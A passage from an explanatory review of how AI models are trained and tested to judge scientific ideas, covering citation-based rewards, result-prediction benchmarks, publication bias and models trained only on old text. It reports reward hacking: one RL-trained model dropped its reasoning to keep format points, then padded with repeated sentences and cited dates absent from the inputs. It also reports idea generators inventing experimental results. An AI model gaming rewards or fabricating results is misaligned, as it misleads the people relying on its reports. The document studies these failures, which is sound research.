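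Studies agree much more closely that a failed replication has little effect on a paper's later citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that the citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and papers that replicated stayed the same after the failures became public, and that only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure. In psychology, von Hippel (2022) found that fewer than 3% of articles citing the original studies also cited the replication attempt. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer) examined critical comments published in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments, and the original papers' citations did not change, even when a comment had found substantive problems.

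Citations are a poor reward for identifying findings that replicate, whichever side is right about the size of the gap. Suppose a model is given pairs of findings, one that replicated and one that failed, and the correct answer is the one that replicated. If the failed finding has more citations in 55% of these pairs, a reward based on citations accepts 45% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones. That gives a $J$ of −0.10, and training pushes the model towards findings that fail. If Yang and Schafmeister are right and there is no difference, $J$ is about zero and the model learns nothing about replication. None of these studies found that replicated findings get more citations. Waiting for more citations wouldn't help, since most researchers who cite a failed finding don't mention the failure.

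All this evidence comes from the social sciences and a few general journals, whereas most of Tong and colleagues' pairs are in physics. Errors may well reduce a paper's citations more in a field where other researchers quickly find out that a method doesn't work. The mouse study is a more difficult case, because if a second laboratory failed to repeat the result, the original paper could go on collecting citations for years, and a judge trained on those citations would keep learning that it was a good paper.

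### Grading reviewers by citations

ReviewGuard uses citations to argue that human reviewers reject important work. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate reviews of machine-learning papers. They then trained it with GRPO to give ratings that match later citations. A paper's citation count $c$ becomes a target rating $\hat{c}$, which is $c/5$ up to a maximum of 10, and a rating $r$ earns

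$$R = 10 - 1.8\,|r - \hat{c}| + \text{bonus}$$

where the bonus is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7, and 0 otherwise. A paper with 30 citations has a target of 6, so a rating of 6 earns 10 and a rating of 4 earns 6.4. For a paper with 200 citations, a rating of 6 earns only 2.8, while a rating of 7 earns 8.6. The bonus encourages the model to take a chance on papers that might become very popular.

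Unlike Tong and colleagues, Rasool and colleagues do not adjust citation counts for field. A good paper in a small area of machine learning may never reach the 50 citations needed for a target of 10, and it then gets the same target as a mediocre paper.

In a test, ReviewGuard rated 1,000 of the most-cited papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers' ratings. It gave 10.2% of these papers at least 7 out of 10, compared with 1.8% for the reviewers, so it still missed about 90% of them.

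This comparison favours ReviewGuard because it judges both sides by citations, which ReviewGuard was trained to predict. The human reviewers were asked instead to decide whether the draft in front of them was sound, clear and original enough to publish, and authors often improve a rejected paper before publishing it elsewhere. The reviewers gave an average score of 5.25 to MMBench, a test for models that handle images and text, which has since received 1,618 citations. Those citations show that many researchers use MMBench, but not that the reviewers were wrong about the version they read.

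ReviewGuard also had much of its advantage before citation training. The version trained only to imitate reviews reached a correlation of 0.681, two-thirds of the way from the human reviewers' correlation to the final model's. Averaging out the noise in reviewers' scores could produce this kind of improvement. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, reached 0.748 without training on the task, though its training data may have included information about how some of these papers had fared.

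Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. The human ratings averaged 5.32 for the hundred most cited papers and 5.06 for the hundred least cited, a very small difference for a correlation of 0.492. Rasool and colleagues describe the high-impact papers as the top 12% of 2,365, or about 284 papers, with at least 120 citations each. The second hundred most cited papers should then average at least 120 citations, but their table gives 46.7. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the exact figures deserve little weight.

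### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues used the smaller version of Scientific Judge as the reward model for Scientific Thinker. During training, Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It does this eight times, and the judge compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

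With four ideas instead of eight, there would be six comparisons. If the ideas won 3, 2, 1 and 0 of them, their rewards would be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. GRPO would turn these into advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the model would become more likely to write ideas like the first two. The tournament makes sense because comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one, and the rewards nearly always differ enough for the model to learn from them. But it only ranks ideas within the group, so the best of four useless ideas still gets a reward of 1.

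Tong and colleagues evaluated the trained 30B model by having GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which of two ideas would receive more citations. Its ideas beat those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the starting papers were newer than those used in training. They beat GPT-5.2's ideas in 61% of comparisons, but Gemini's in only 43%.

Citation training explains only part of Thinker's improvement. Tong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a judge that had never trained on citations, and the resulting model still beat the untrained version 73.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. A judge without citation training therefore produced most of the gain. Some of what Thinker learned may be how to write abstracts that language models like, since Gemini preferred one of Thinker's ideas partly because it was "better-branded".

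The judge also trained on abstracts of finished papers, but the ideas it scores are written as abstracts of papers that don't exist. Tong and colleagues asked for an abstract like one in a typical academic paper, so the models included results. One of Thinker's abstracts claims that a new way of training language models finds more correct answers in mathematics and programming, though nobody had run the experiment. The model made up results before citation training too, so the training didn't introduce the habit, but the reward can't discourage it. Given the mouse study, such a model could write that the drug also works in older mice with advanced disease, and the judge might well score this above an honest proposal to test whether it does.

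In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that Tong and colleagues' judge compares papers with different aims, so its judgments can reflect a topic's popularity or the wording of results in an abstract. To address this, they had a language model extract the research goal and the idea from about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They then divided the papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more, and trained a reward model to predict the class from the goal and the idea.

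The trained model chose the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and 20% for guessing. Part of that lead must come from learning where the class boundaries lie, which GPT-5 had no chance to do. Rank correlation with the true classes is a fairer comparison, and the trained model is still well ahead, at 0.756 compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.

Each goal in the training data comes with only one idea, though, so the reward model is never trained on both a good and a bad idea for the same goal. It can predict many of the classes from the goal alone, because some goals are more popular than others. This matters less when the reward model is used to train an idea generator with GRPO, which compares four ideas for the same goal, so the goal's popularity affects all four equally. The differences between their scores then depend on how the reward model scores the ideas themselves,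 which it had the least opportunity to learn.

By majority vote, three GPT models judged 30.66% of the generator's ideas impactful before training and 51.66% after, comparing each idea with the published one for the same goal. Ratings from all three improved with training, but their levels differed widely. GPT-4.1 judged 81.8% of the trained model's ideas impactful, and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%. The trained model wrote more specific and technical proposals, which can appeal to a grader whether or not the method would work. Its proposal for a system to detect fake faces included a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, even though Kale and colleagues had removed results from the training examples.

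Neither group carried out any of the ideas. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the AI ideas lost their lead once the ideas were carried out. Si and colleagues paid roughly $2,900 per project, so carrying out 20 of Thinker's ideas and 20 from its untrained version would cost about $116,000, excluding computing costs. It would probably cost less if coding agents did some of the work.

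## Predicting experimental results from the published record

Journals have published the results of millions of experiments, and using these results as training signal is much cheaper than running new experiments. A developer can show a model an experiment's method, hide the result, and compare the model's prediction with the reported result. Unlike ratings and citations, these results come from experiments, and predicting them is close to judging whether a proposed study will work. The weakness is that the reported results may be wrong.

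### Real and altered abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of this kind. Neuroscientists rewrote the results in 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023, but left the background and methods unchanged. They might change "decreases" to "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions, and they had to keep the abstract coherent so that logic alone would not reveal the fake. The test-taker sees both versions and picks the real one, and guessing scores 50%.

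The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each version was to the model, using a measure called perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of the abstract's $t$ tokens, given the tokens before it. The expression in brackets is the pretraining penalty averaged over those tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

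Suppose the abstract of the hypothetical mouse study has 200 tokens, and the only difference between the two versions is that treated mice stayed on the rod "longer" in the real one and "shorter" in the altered one. If the model gives "longer" a probability of 50% and "shorter" 5%, and every other token has the same probability in both versions, then when the real abstract has a perplexity of 10, the altered one has a perplexity of about 10.12. The score depends only on which version has the lower perplexity, so the small size of the gap doesn't affect it.

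The 15 models averaged 81.4% on BrainBench, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. The human average rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item were counted. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Luo and colleagues then trained one of these small models, Mistral-7B, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which improved its score by 3%. All of these models are now obsolete, so BrainBench matters mainly for its method.

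The models could have seen the abstracts during training, so Luo and colleagues checked for this. One of their several checks compares a passage's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it, with how well an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. If a passage compresses badly but the model predicts it well, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, and the BrainBench abstracts didn't. But where the training data was known, papers in it scored much like papers outside it, so this check would probably miss an abstract that appeared in the training data only once.

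Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the early ones were more likely to have circulated as preprints before training ended. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and all of the test abstracts, and it still beat the human experts.

Memorisation therefore explains little of the result, but the test is still not a forecast. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with altered results, so they were using the background and methods. The original authors wrote that background after they knew their results. They probably chose which earlier work to mention with those results in mind, which would give the models hints that a proposal for an experiment nobody has run doesn't contain.

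*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also excel at BrainBench. Such a model processes the results before the methods, so a high score doesn't require reasoning forward from a method to its outcome. Learning which methods and results tend to occur together in abstracts seems to be enough, and those patterns contain information about neuroscience, or at least about what neuroscientists publish.

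The same abstracts also tended to be hard for different models. Their difficulty correlated at 0.75 between pairs of models, but at only 0.15 between models and people. A panel of models would therefore share many mistakes, and adding a neuroscientist would help more than adding another model.

### Forecasting advances after the cutoff

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CUSP, a much larger test covering 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The advances come from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, popular AI papers, and records of AI benchmark scores. GPT-4o turned each advance into questions about whether it would happen by a given date, which method would achieve it, how to go about it, and when it would appear. Grok-3 checked the questions.

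OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79.2% of the time for advances after its August 2025 knowledge cutoff, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49.1% on yes-or-no questions about whether an advance after the cutoff would happen. Always answering "no" would have scored 57% on the full set of yes-or-no questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise a plausible mechanism but can't tell whether an advance will take place.

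The yes-or-no questions whose correct answer is "yes" restate a published finding. For the "no" questions, GPT-4o changed a detail of a published finding, for example by raising a number or adding a condition. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" to the real and the altered claims, over all dates. $J$ is the difference between the two rates.

| Model | "Yes" to real claims | "Yes" to altered claims | *J* |
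|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 60.3% | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 | 93.2% | 90.8% | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 30.0% | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.7% | 50.8% | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 23.4% | −0.04 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.6% | 22.4% | −0.05 |

These models would be useless or slightly harmful as verifiers. They differ greatly in how often they output "yes", but none can distinguish the real claims from the altered ones.

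However, nobody showed that the altered claims were false. Grok-3 was given only the paper's abstract, with instructions to use no outside knowledge, and passed an altered claim if the abstract no longer directly supported it. One paper reported that drugs acting on an opioid receptor in a certain way made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without worsening some side effects. The altered question was whether a method would "show preference for GTP release without enhancing or prolonging opioid antinociceptive effects in mice", meaning that the drugs acted the same way but didn't improve pain relief. GPT-5.4 rated this more likely than not and was marked wrong. But the altered claim is broader than the original. Some drug may well fit it, and nothing in the paper rules that out.

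Altered benchmark scores don't have this problem, because public records show whether any system reached 90% on a given test by a given date. But only 59 of the 3,656 altered questions came from those records.

Wrong labels alone would not make a good forecaster score near chance. If a third of the altered claims were true, and a model said "yes" to those as often as to the real claims, the measured $J$ would be two-thirds of the correct value. Correcting for this would raise GPT-5.4's $J$ only from 0.03 to 0.05. Wrong labels lower the measured $J$ more if the altered claims are often easier to satisfy than the originals, as in the opioid example, because a sensible forecaster would then say "yes" to the altered claims more often.

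Another difficulty is that the real claims are so specific that a forecaster should usually consider them unlikely. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to the original opioid question because the chance of that exact finding by that date was fairly low. That was good reasoning, but the finding is on the list only because it happened.

Two of Wu and colleagues' results support the view that these yes-or-no questions measure something other than foresight. GPT-5.4 scored only 50.3% on advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about in training. When it had unrestricted web search and could look up the papers, it picked the right method 95.6% of the time but scored only 59.9% on the yes-or-no questions. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to carelessness and show a case where the model overlooked an added condition about particle size, but in some other cases the model may have been right.

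Other evidence suggests that most of the labels are usable. With unrestricted search, the older GPT-4o scored 77.9%. On 100 AI-related advances, people given the same background material as GPT-4o scored 73.0% on the yes-or-no questions, compared with 52.5% for the model, and 67.0% on choosing the method, compared with 40.0%. They had to skip any advances they recognised, but they answered after many of the advances had happened, and someone who works in AI can have a good idea of how the field has developed without recognising a particular paper.

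The 79.2% for choosing the right method also needs some caution. GPT-4o wrote the incorrect options, and the true one may be easier to pick out because it describes something that somebody built. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method without seeing any options, its answers averaged only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the one that worked. This score doesn't measure whether the proposed methods would have worked, and some may have been good methods that nobody tried.

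All six models predicted that advances would appear later than they did, and GPT-5.4's predictions were late by an average of 9.5 months. An AI system also passed 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, in May 2026, earlier than all six had predicted. A funder that relied on these predictions would systematically underestimate the pace of research.

### Predictions without a short list of answers

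*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) avoids invented false claims by describing an experiment's set-up and measurements and asking for the result. Its 405 questions come from physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. About 40% are multiple-choice, 28% require a number within a range that experts set, and the rest need a written answer, which a language model grades with an expert's rubric. Writing and checking the questions took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000, or about $830 per question.

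The 15 models, with no web access, scored between 14% and 26%. Experts working in their own subfields scored about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options, would earn about 10 to 13% overall, so even the best model did only modestly better than guessing. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, so today's scores may be higher.

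The contrast with BrainBench's 81.4% comes largely from the form of the question. People can often recognise which of two results is more plausible even when they couldn't predict the result unaided. In the mouse study, guessing that treated mice stayed on the rod longer is easier than predicting how many seconds longer. A laboratory choosing among experiments usually needs something between a choice of two results and an exact figure.

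Sehwag and colleagues also asked the experts and models to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the answer, the difficulty of the question, and how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment. The experts answered correctly about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to predict and about 80% on those they rated very predictable. The models scored about 20% whichever predictability rating they gave.

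This makes the experts much more useful than their average suggests. Suppose they had used only the lowest and highest ratings. An overall score of 20% would then mean that they called 20 of every 100 questions predictable and got 16 of those right, along with 4 of the other 80. A laboratory could rely on the predictions for those 20 questions and run experiments for the rest. If a model were right 20% of the time at every level of confidence, the laboratory would not know which of its predictions to use.

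The models' answers were more accurate on the questions that *experts* rated as predictable, so people could help decide when to trust a model. On BrainBench, the models were also more often right when the gap in perplexity was large. The results on confidence may differ because Luo and colleagues measured it from the model's internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues had to rely on the number the model wrote down, since many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities. A model's stated confidence may be a poor measure of how certain it is.

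Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while facts the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. Most models already knew more than 70% of the experts' facts, yet they still did better when the prompt included them. Knowing which facts are relevant to an experiment seems to be a separate skill from knowing the facts, and these models were worse at it.

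### Training on benchmark results

The models in these tests had learned about experiments mostly by predicting text. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) instead train a model directly on how ideas turned out. Si and colleagues had suggested something similar as an easier alternative to carrying out every idea.

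Mule and colleagues collected language-processing rankings from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their scores on shared benchmarks. They traced each entry to the paper that introduced the method and had a language model describe the idea without its results. Two ideas tested on the same benchmark make a pair, and the one with the higher score is the right answer.

A gap of two points may be large on one benchmark and trivial on another, so the researchers rescaled each benchmark's scores to run from 0 to 1. If the worst method scored 60 and the best 90, a score of 75 becomes 0.5 and a score of 82.5 becomes 0.75. The researchers then kept pairs of ideas whose rescaled scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations. If the standard deviation on this benchmark is 0.25, the ideas that scored 75 and 82.5 are one standard deviation apart and count as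 a hard pair. Leaving out near-ties makes the test easier. The final dataset has 10,619 training pairs and 869 test pairs, and no idea appears in both sets.

As in Tong and colleagues' work on citations, an answer counts only if the model gives it with the two ideas in both orders, so independent guessing scores 25%. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 20.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. Some of Qwen's gain came from learning to ignore the order of the ideas, but its accuracy in a single order also rose by at least 17 percentage points. Its lead over GPT-5 in single-order accuracy is less certain, because GPT-5's could have been as high as 80.6% and Qwen's as low as 77.1%.

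The more important test used 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results reported in 2024 or later. The same trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Another version, trained with reinforcement learning, reached 49.1%. Most of the advantage over GPT-5 therefore disappeared on newer papers in other areas. On a separate set of 1,750 pairs from a team that included Wen and Si, the reinforcement-learning version scored 67.5%, while GPT-4.1 with access to a search tool had scored 51.4%. What the model learned in training evidently transfers to other collections of ideas, but how well it transfers varies a lot.

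Part of what the model learned may be of little use for choosing new ideas. Newer methods usually beat older ones, partly because they build on larger language models, and nearly all the trained versions favoured the newer idea in the pairs with the widest gaps. That preference improves scores when the ranked ideas span many years, but it doesn't help a laboratory choose among ten ideas its researchers had this week. The test ideas also came from the same years as the training ideas, so the main result doesn't show that the model can forecast the next year's research.

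Mule and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its choices, so they trained some versions with methods related to GRPO. They gave 3 points for a correct choice, subtracted 3 for a wrong one, and added up to 1 for following the required format. Partway through training, one version stopped writing any reasoning but still earned the format points. After the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each choice. Another version kept shortening its explanations, and sometimes justified a choice by calling one idea "more recent" when neither description contained a date.

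A third version, first trained on explanations taken from papers, continued to write coherent arguments but scored 71.35%, the same as the version that wrote superficial ones. The quality of the written reasons apparently had little to do with the accuracy of the choices, so researchers should be slow to treat a good explanation as evidence that a prediction is right. The reward depended only on the choice and the layout, not the argument.

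Benchmark scores are still a much more direct signal of whether a study will work than experts' excitement or citations. They come from experiments, and a program can compare them. But they cover only fields that measure progress on shared benchmarks. Biology, for example, has no table that ranks treatments for mice by how long the animals stay on a rotating rod. Mule and colleagues also have not yet tested whether choosing ideas with their model leads to better research.

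### Results that nobody published

Another limitation of both rankings and journals is that they rarely include failed ideas. Researchers are less likely to write up null results, and journals are less likely to accept them. A small calculation shows how this publication bias affects a model that learns from the record.

Suppose laboratories test 1,000 drugs for a disease in mice, and 100 of them slow the disease, with an effect of *d* = 0.5. With 12 mice per group, a study detects such an effect about 22% of the time, while a useless drug appears to work 2.5% of the time. The laboratories will get about 22 correct positive results and about 23 false ones. Now suppose journals publish all 45 positive results but only 5% of the others.

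| | All studies | Published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Drug appears to work | 45 | 45 |
| No clear effect | 955 | 48 |
| Share that appear to work | 4.5% | 48% |

A model trained on the published studies would learn that such drugs appear to help about half the time, even though the rate across all studies is under 5%. The error is systematic because nearly all the unpublished studies showed no benefit.

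Published effects are also too large. With 12 mice per group, a difference reaches statistical significance only if the measured *d* is at least about 0.85. If times on the rod have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, a drug that really adds 10 seconds gets a positive result only when the treated mice happen to stay on at least 17 seconds longer on average. A model that learned from those papers would predict an effect at least 70% too large, and its prediction would match the next published paper quite well.

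A test such as BrainBench can't detect either error, because its answers come from the same kind of papers. A model that picked the real abstract for all 45 positive studies would score 100%, even though only about half of those drugs work. If other laboratories repeated the 45 studies with 48 mice per group, only about 15 or 16 would succeed. CUSP, which draws heavily on *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, selects even more strongly for success. Its "no" questions had to be invented, partly because those journals publish so few failures.

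It would help to train models on records that omit fewer failures. Some journals accept registered reports, which they agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Failures appear in these at closer to their real rate, but registered reports are much rarer than ordinary papers. A company that runs its own automated experiments can also keep every result, including the uninteresting ones.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

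A replication provides a label that doesn't depend on the original authors' results or on what a journal's editors found interesting. Rerunning a study's analysis is not a substitute, because it uses the same data. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the SCORE programme to test whether groups of people and computer programs could predict which social-science findings would replicate. About half of the findings SCORE tested replicated, so a program that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time.

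In 2020, Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict whether findings would replicate, using the text of papers from the project that repeated 100 psychology experiments. On other studies that researchers had repeated, the model was right 65 to 78% of the time. That was about as accurate as prediction markets, in which researchers bet on which findings will replicate. The model did better with the papers' words than with their reported statistics.

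If half the findings replicate and a program makes both kinds of error equally often, an accuracy of 65 to 78% gives a $J$ of 0.30 to 0.56. That would be a useful training signal if the errors were random, and running the program costs almost nothing per paper. But a model rewarded by this program could learn to imitate the writing in papers whose findings replicate, without making its own claims any more reliable. People who bet on a finding can at least judge whether the effect is plausible and the sample large enough, although they too read only what the authors chose to write.

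Even a perfect program of this kind would answer only one of the four questions, because a false claim can replicate, as with the mild stimulant. Replication labels are also scarce, because someone has to repeat a study to produce each new one. Mule and colleagues, by contrast, could take more than 11,000 pairs from existing rankings.

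## Models trained only on old text

Later research has already settled many old scientific claims, so developers can use those verdicts without paying to repeat the studies. A developer could give a judge model the evidence on relativity as it stood in 1905, ask for a verdict, and compare that verdict with what physicists eventually concluded. But a modern language model was trained on text that includes the outcome, so it can endorse relativity without weighing any evidence. Forecasting tests avoid this problem by using results newer than the model, but it may take decades to learn which of those results hold up.

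*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend it is an earlier year, such as 1905, does not reliably remove its knowledge of what came later. Developers can instead disguise the claim so that the model doesn't recognise it, or train a model only on text from that year or earlier.

### Hiding the names

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of the first option. A 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model had to choose which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, meaning one that makes the same predictions with less theoretical machinery. Guessing would score 50%. Three of the five episodes were historical, and the researchers constructed the other two. The first version of each episode kept the original names. In the second, the researchers replaced every name and symbol with a meaningless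 one, and in the third they also removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. They asked about each episode 12 times per version, in random order.

| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy, or dust that dims distant supernovae | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity, or Lorentz's aether theory | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals, or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
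| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaves as though it is recalling the answer rather than judging. The results on the constructed episodes cast doubt on that conclusion. The model presumably had no history of those episodes to recall, yet disguising them lowered its score by 58 percentage points, compared with 25 points on the three historical ones. Much of the drop may occur because a problem is harder to follow when all its terms are meaningless.

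Relativity had the opposite problem. The formula $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever letters it uses, so the disguise didn't work, and the model was right every time. The sample is also very small. The 60 trials are closer to five observations, because asking one model the same question 12 times doesn't produce 12 independent results. The experiment shows that disguising a claim is an unreliable way to test judgement, but it doesn't establish how much of a modern model's apparent judgement is memory.

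### Training on text that stops in 1913

The second option is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library. Papers from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, make up only 0.13%, so most of the model's information about science comes from books.

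Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie in *Introducing talkie* as the largest model they know of that was trained only on old text. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States.

Scans of old books contain modern text, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits, which Luo and colleagues removed. They also built the model's token vocabulary from the old text to keep out modern words. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to spot documents containing phrases too modern for their supposed date. They also avoided the most accurate programs for reading scans, which are language models and sometimes insert modern facts. Conventional programs make so many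 mistakes that a model trained on their output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people transcribed. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%.

The next difficulty is teaching the model to answer questions, since developers usually use examples written by modern people or models. Luo and colleagues took each answer from an old document and rejected it if it contained any word that wasn't in the source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked the questions for later knowledge. TypewriterLM then learned from these examples to write questions itself, which produced another 287,860 question-answer pairs.

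Levine and colleagues also began with old sources, such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to reward Talkie for following instructions. Its average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They admit that this shapes the model in modern ways, and an earlier version wrote in bulleted lists after the training.

### Looking for leaks

Luo and colleagues tested for leakage with short descriptions of historical events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured how much each description surprised the model:

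$$\text{surprise} = \frac{\text{total pretraining penalty}}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter) for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones, while a modern model's score stayed fairly flat over the whole period. This is good evidence that the cutoff is real for most events, but a few leaks wouldn't show up in an average. If one of 1,000 later events were as unsurprising as the earlier ones, the average would fall by less than 0.001.

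They therefore also asked the models what each event was and when it happened, and a Gemini model graded the answers. The question-answering version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. For Talkie, the figures were 34.5% and 0.0%. When the year didn't have to be correct, the figures for later events were 0.6% for TypewriterLM and 0.9% for Talkie.

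These low leakage rates can understate how much later text leaked into training, because a model that recalls little will also recall little of what leaked. If TypewriterLM recalls later events at the same 6.2% rate as earlier ones, then its training text contains about 16 later events for each leaked answer. Talkie also shows clear leaks in ordinary use despite its low score. Levine and colleagues found that it can produce some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

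Luo and colleagues traced one leak to library catalogues that date volumes by the year their series began, which let later volumes pass the filter. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from a congressional journal that began in 1789. The same mistake could easily let in modern physics, since many scientific journals still being published began before 1913.

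Luo and colleagues have released their corpus, so anyone can look for more leaks. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Levine promised in April 2026 to publish more about Talkie's corpus, and to release the data or scripts if possible.

### How good are these models?

TypewriterLM and Talkie do too poorly on school science to be credible judges of relativity yet. On the harder half of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, TypewriterLM scores 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%, where guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scores 51.6%. Modern wording accounts for some of the gap on tests like this. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

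These models do best when they don't have to write an answer. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers taken from texts of the time. One scoring method compares the probabilities a model gives to the real answer and to false ones, much as BrainBench did with abstracts. By this measure, Talkie led the open models. On questions that required filling gaps in old texts, it was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same design trained on the modern web. But when the models had to write answers, commercial models did better than those trained on old text.

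Training Talkie to converse also lowered its score on knowledge and inference questions from 44.0% to 25.1%. A developer who wanted to judge claims by what was known in 1930 would probably get better results from the original model's probabilities than from the conversational model's answers.

Some evidence suggests that these models can go beyond the text they were trained on. Given examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, Talkie wrote a few correct programs. In one case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. Levine and colleagues plan much larger models and estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT.

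### A Victorian model meets quantum physics

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He trained one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, by reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of light from hot objects, and radioactive decay. The model has to reason about why the physics it learned fails. Its score of 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation was the highest it reached during training, so this figure probably slightly overstates the model's ability. Later versions scored higher.

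A good answer from GPT-1900 could have come from several sources besides its own reasoning. According to Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the underlying model was trained on some text from after 1900, and he has built a separate version without that text. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the conversational model he describes as the foundation for his physics models, was also trained on physics texts up to 1905.

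Those five years matter because, of the three puzzles, only the photoelectric effect still lacked its modern explanation at the start of 1905. Max Planck had explained the spectrum of hot objects in 1900 by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts, and Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had explained radioactivity in 1902 as one element turning into another. Hla writes that *GPT-1905*, a sister model with a 1905 cutoff, has learned about Planck's early work.

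The conversational training may also leak modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues report that modern language models wrote the answers GPT-1900 learned from. Reinforcement learning can leak it too, because the model's explanations are scored by a grader with modern knowledge, including that light comes in quanta. If the grader gives higher scores to explanations that lean that way, it steers the model towards the discovery.

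The model is also very weak. The original GPT-1900 scores 23.9% on the harder ARC questions, no better than guessing. If such a model writes a sentence that sounds like quantum theory, or fails to, the result is poor evidence of whether nineteenth-century text was enough to reach the idea.

### The Einstein test

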